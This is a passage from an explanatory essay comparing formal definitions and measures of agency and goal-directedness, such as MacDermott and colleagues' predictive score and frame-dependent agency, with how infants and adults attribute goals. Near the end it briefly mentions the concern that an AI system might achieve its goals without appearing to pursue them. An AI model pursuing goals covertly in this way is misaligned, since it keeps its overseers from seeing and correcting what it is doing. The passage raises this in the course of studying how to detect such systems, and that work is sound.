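Kenton and colleagues use the pipe example to criticise the earlier proposal, which they describe as a test of whether a goal gives a shorter description of what a system does. They argue that this test could classify the rock as an agent. That criticism seems too strong, because the calculation also includes devices, and "it stays where it is" is a very simple rule. Their criticism is stronger when a system makes only one choice between two options. Any description of that choice is already short, so there is little to compare, even though such a system can adapt.

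Their test gives some surprising answers. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for a cooler. The same applies to most programs trained by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the finished program, whose learned settings no longer change, generally does not.

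Changing the subject could cause trouble here. A finished program might steer a robot around furniture to a charging dock, and many people would say that it has a goal. The statement "It is not an agent" would be true by this definition, but it would be very misleading to them.

Current language models are harder to classify. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models adjust to what is in a conversation without changing their learned settings. If a model reads that a tool now works differently, it could change how it uses the tool, which looks like adaptation.

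Miehling and colleagues also turn the test into a scale. They rank systems by how each one chooses actions, represents their results and adapts, with a thermostat at the bottom and a human at the top. They say the thermostat has no agency because it can't adapt, so their scale has a cut-off with degrees above it. They acknowledge that AI researchers use looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

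### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that is graded from the start. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* options, the measure is:

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [log P(choice | goal, β) − log(1/n)]

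As in inverse planning, β sets how reliably a system with that goal would choose well. The observer uses whichever β best predicts the actual choices, so an incompetent system can still score above zero. When there are several choices, the total score is the sum of the scores for each.

A mouse that sees which side the cheese is on might go towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts an 80% chance, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0.

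A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. That score seems sensible if the mouse is afraid of cheese, but it is odd to call the mouse highly goal-directed towards getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that researchers could give such cases a minus sign, but they keep the simpler version.

These numbers don't measure how much of an agent something is. Ten two-way choices allow a maximum score of 6.9, ten times the maximum for one choice, so a chess program can outscore a mouse just by having more decisions to make. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best possible behaviour for reaching it scored lower, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying.

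A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly would get the maximum score possible for its one choice. The measure compares it only with random behaviour, not with a simple device, so it can't show that the thermostat needn't be described as having a goal. The proposals differ most clearly on this thermostat, which is borderline for Orseau and colleagues and not an agent for Kenton and colleagues.

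The choice of what to measure matters even more. A system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances can get the maximum score if its goal is defined as doing exactly what it does. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, since we could say that it wants to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring effects in the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and warn that scoring a language model on its own text would not be very informative.

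Later researchers have tried to separate pursuing a goal from being good at achieving it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 measure that accounts for a language model's capabilities. By this measure, goal-directedness was distinct from performance and carried over from one task to another. This is closer to everyday judgement, since people can see a chess beginner as trying just as hard to win as a grandmaster. But the paper also cautions that observers can identify a goal with certainty only under strong assumptions. They would need to see everything relevant and test the system in environments of their own design, and the system would need to make the best choices and generalise perfectly. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

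### Who decides what counts?

All of these proposals require someone to make choices before the calculation starts. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that these choices are unavoidable. They propose that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and together these choices make up a *reference frame*.

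For example, a person exploring a room with a stick could count as one system with the stick or as a separate system using it. Which system is the source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20, so the observer needs some principle for excluding trivial goals. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing how it responds to a given input.

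The argument explains why people disagree so much about the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues get opposite answers about whether it is an agent, depending on whether they consider the thermostat alone or include its designers.

But Abel and colleagues also call the observer's choices arbitrary, which goes further than their examples support. Some choices are much more useful than others. Nobody could predict much by treating half a thermostat and a nearby chair as one system. The researchers leave open how to choose a good frame, but suggest that its power to predict or explain could be one standard. They also say that their argument is philosophical and not yet proved mathematically.

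A concept can depend on a frame without being vague. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are exact. Similarly, whether a robot vacuum is an agent could have a definite answer in every frame, even if people give different answers because they have different frames in mind. This fits the finding that people seem to use several concepts of an agent, but it leaves open whether each concept is also vague.

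### What the proposals keep and what they drop

| Proposal | Efficiency | Sensitivity to constraints | Degrees | Speed, appearance and feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | kept, allowing for mistakes | kept | of confidence | dropped |
| Kenton and colleagues | not measured | kept, as the main test | dropped | dropped |
| MacDermott and colleagues | kept, allowing for mistakes | kept | of goal-directedness | dropped |
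| Abel and colleagues | depends on the frame | depends on the frame | dropped, but could be added | dropped |

The proposed formal definitions are closest to goal attribution. Both involve comparing what something does with what its surroundings allow, as infants and adults do when they watch a shape go around a wall. The definitions have much less in common with perceived animacy, which can depend on how fast a dot moves or which way a rectangle points.

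A formal definition of agency is probably better for most purposes if it ignores speed and appearance. A climbing vine can look purposeful in a time-lapse film, though hardly anyone notices the same movement at normal speed. Giving a program a face makes no difference to whether it will find its way around a restriction. A definition can also reasonably leave out the capacity to feel, since people separate it from agency in surveys, but someone who wants to know whether it is wrong to harm a robot will need more than a measure of its goals.

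Surveys of rated agency combine planning, self-control, memory and morality into one score, but none of the four proposals does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) come closer to the surveys in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, but keep the dimensions separate. After comparing seven definitions from computer science, they give each AI system a profile of its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can do. With a profile, there is no need to decide whether a chess program is more of an agent than a dog.

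Work from 2026 offers no single replacement for these definitions, and some of it would exclude things that people readily treat as agents. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties goals to a system's tendency to maintain the conditions it needs to survive, so a machine does not have a goal just because its designer gave it a target. To be an agent in the paper's strong sense, a system must also be able to anticipate. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) also starts from living things' need to maintain themselves, although its purpose is to analyse AI. Infants don't seem to apply either standard, since they attribute goals to boxes that are not maintaining anything.

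*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that is closer to the graded proposals. The test draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent, and it grades an AI system separately on purpose, foresight, volition and commitment over time. The lowest level for purpose is "purely reactive" behaviour, which would presumably include that of a wall-following vacuum. The test also checks whether a system keeps its goal when someone tries to talk it into another, which resembles the commitment that viewers see in a wolf that sticks to one sheep.

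Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, separates continuing to exist as a distinct object from being able to make a difference, and measures the second by how much a system's available actions can change what happens outside it. A system scores zero if it has only one possible action, however active it looks, or if it follows an outside timetable. If the observer mistakes the timetable for the system's own choices, however, the system appears to have one bit of control. This is a helpful warning, but the evidence comes from a tiny simulated world, and Tsiokos says it establishes nothing about goals.

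### What everyday judgements can contribute

If the aim is explication, a formal definition doesn't have to match everything people say about agents, but it should still agree with some everyday judgements, because otherwise nothing would make it a definition of *agency* in particular.

Most obviously, everyday judgments provide test cases for formal definitions. A definition that classifies a stone as an agent and a dog as an object has failed. Matched pairs, such as the two versions of the barrier scene, are more informative because only one thing changes between them. A definition that gave both circles the same score would miss a difference that one-year-olds notice. Researchers should be more careful with cases on which people disagree. Ngöbe adults and US students gave such different answers about plants and the sun that no definition could match both groups' judgments.

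Everyday judgement can also suggest features to include in a formal definition. Young infants attributed a goal only to the box that varied its detour, which the efficiency principle has trouble explaining. Comparing agents with devices offers an explanation. A single fixed rule can account for a detour that never changes, but varied detours need a more complicated rule, while "it wants to reach the target" explains both. If that is right, researchers should test whether an AI system reaches the same result by different routes, not just how often it succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues similarly propose changing a system's circumstances to tell its real goals from apparent ones.

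People's mistakes also show where a definition should disagree with them. Viewers fail to notice a wolf that veers up to 60° from a direct line to its sheep, even though it catches the sheep efficiently. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would detect it. Suppose a disc can choose among many evenly spaced headings, and the goal is to get as close to the sheep as possible with each step. An aimless disc scores 0, the wolf that veers up to 60° scores about 0.9 per choice, and a wolf that veers up to 30°, about the limit at which people still notice it, scores roughly 1.6. Adjusting the measure to agree with viewers would make it worse at finding the kind of system that alignment researchers worry about, one that achieves its goals without appearing to pursue them.

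The opposite mistake is to credit something with goals because it talks well. ELIZA kept up a conversation without pursuing any of the goals a user might have read into its questions. People don't always make this mistake, and they rate chatbots higher for thinking than for having goals of their own. But formal measures can lead to a similar mistake. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that definitions based only on behaviour may fail to distinguish imitating an agent from being one, and argues that researchers should look at the system's internal mechanism.

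A chatbot that talks well may also have goals, especially if it can use tools, but looking inside a large AI system to check is still difficult. It would be fairer to ignore how the system describes itself and test what it brings about outside the conversation. If someone blocks the usual way to finish a task and the system finds another, that is better evidence of a goal than anything it says about wanting to help.
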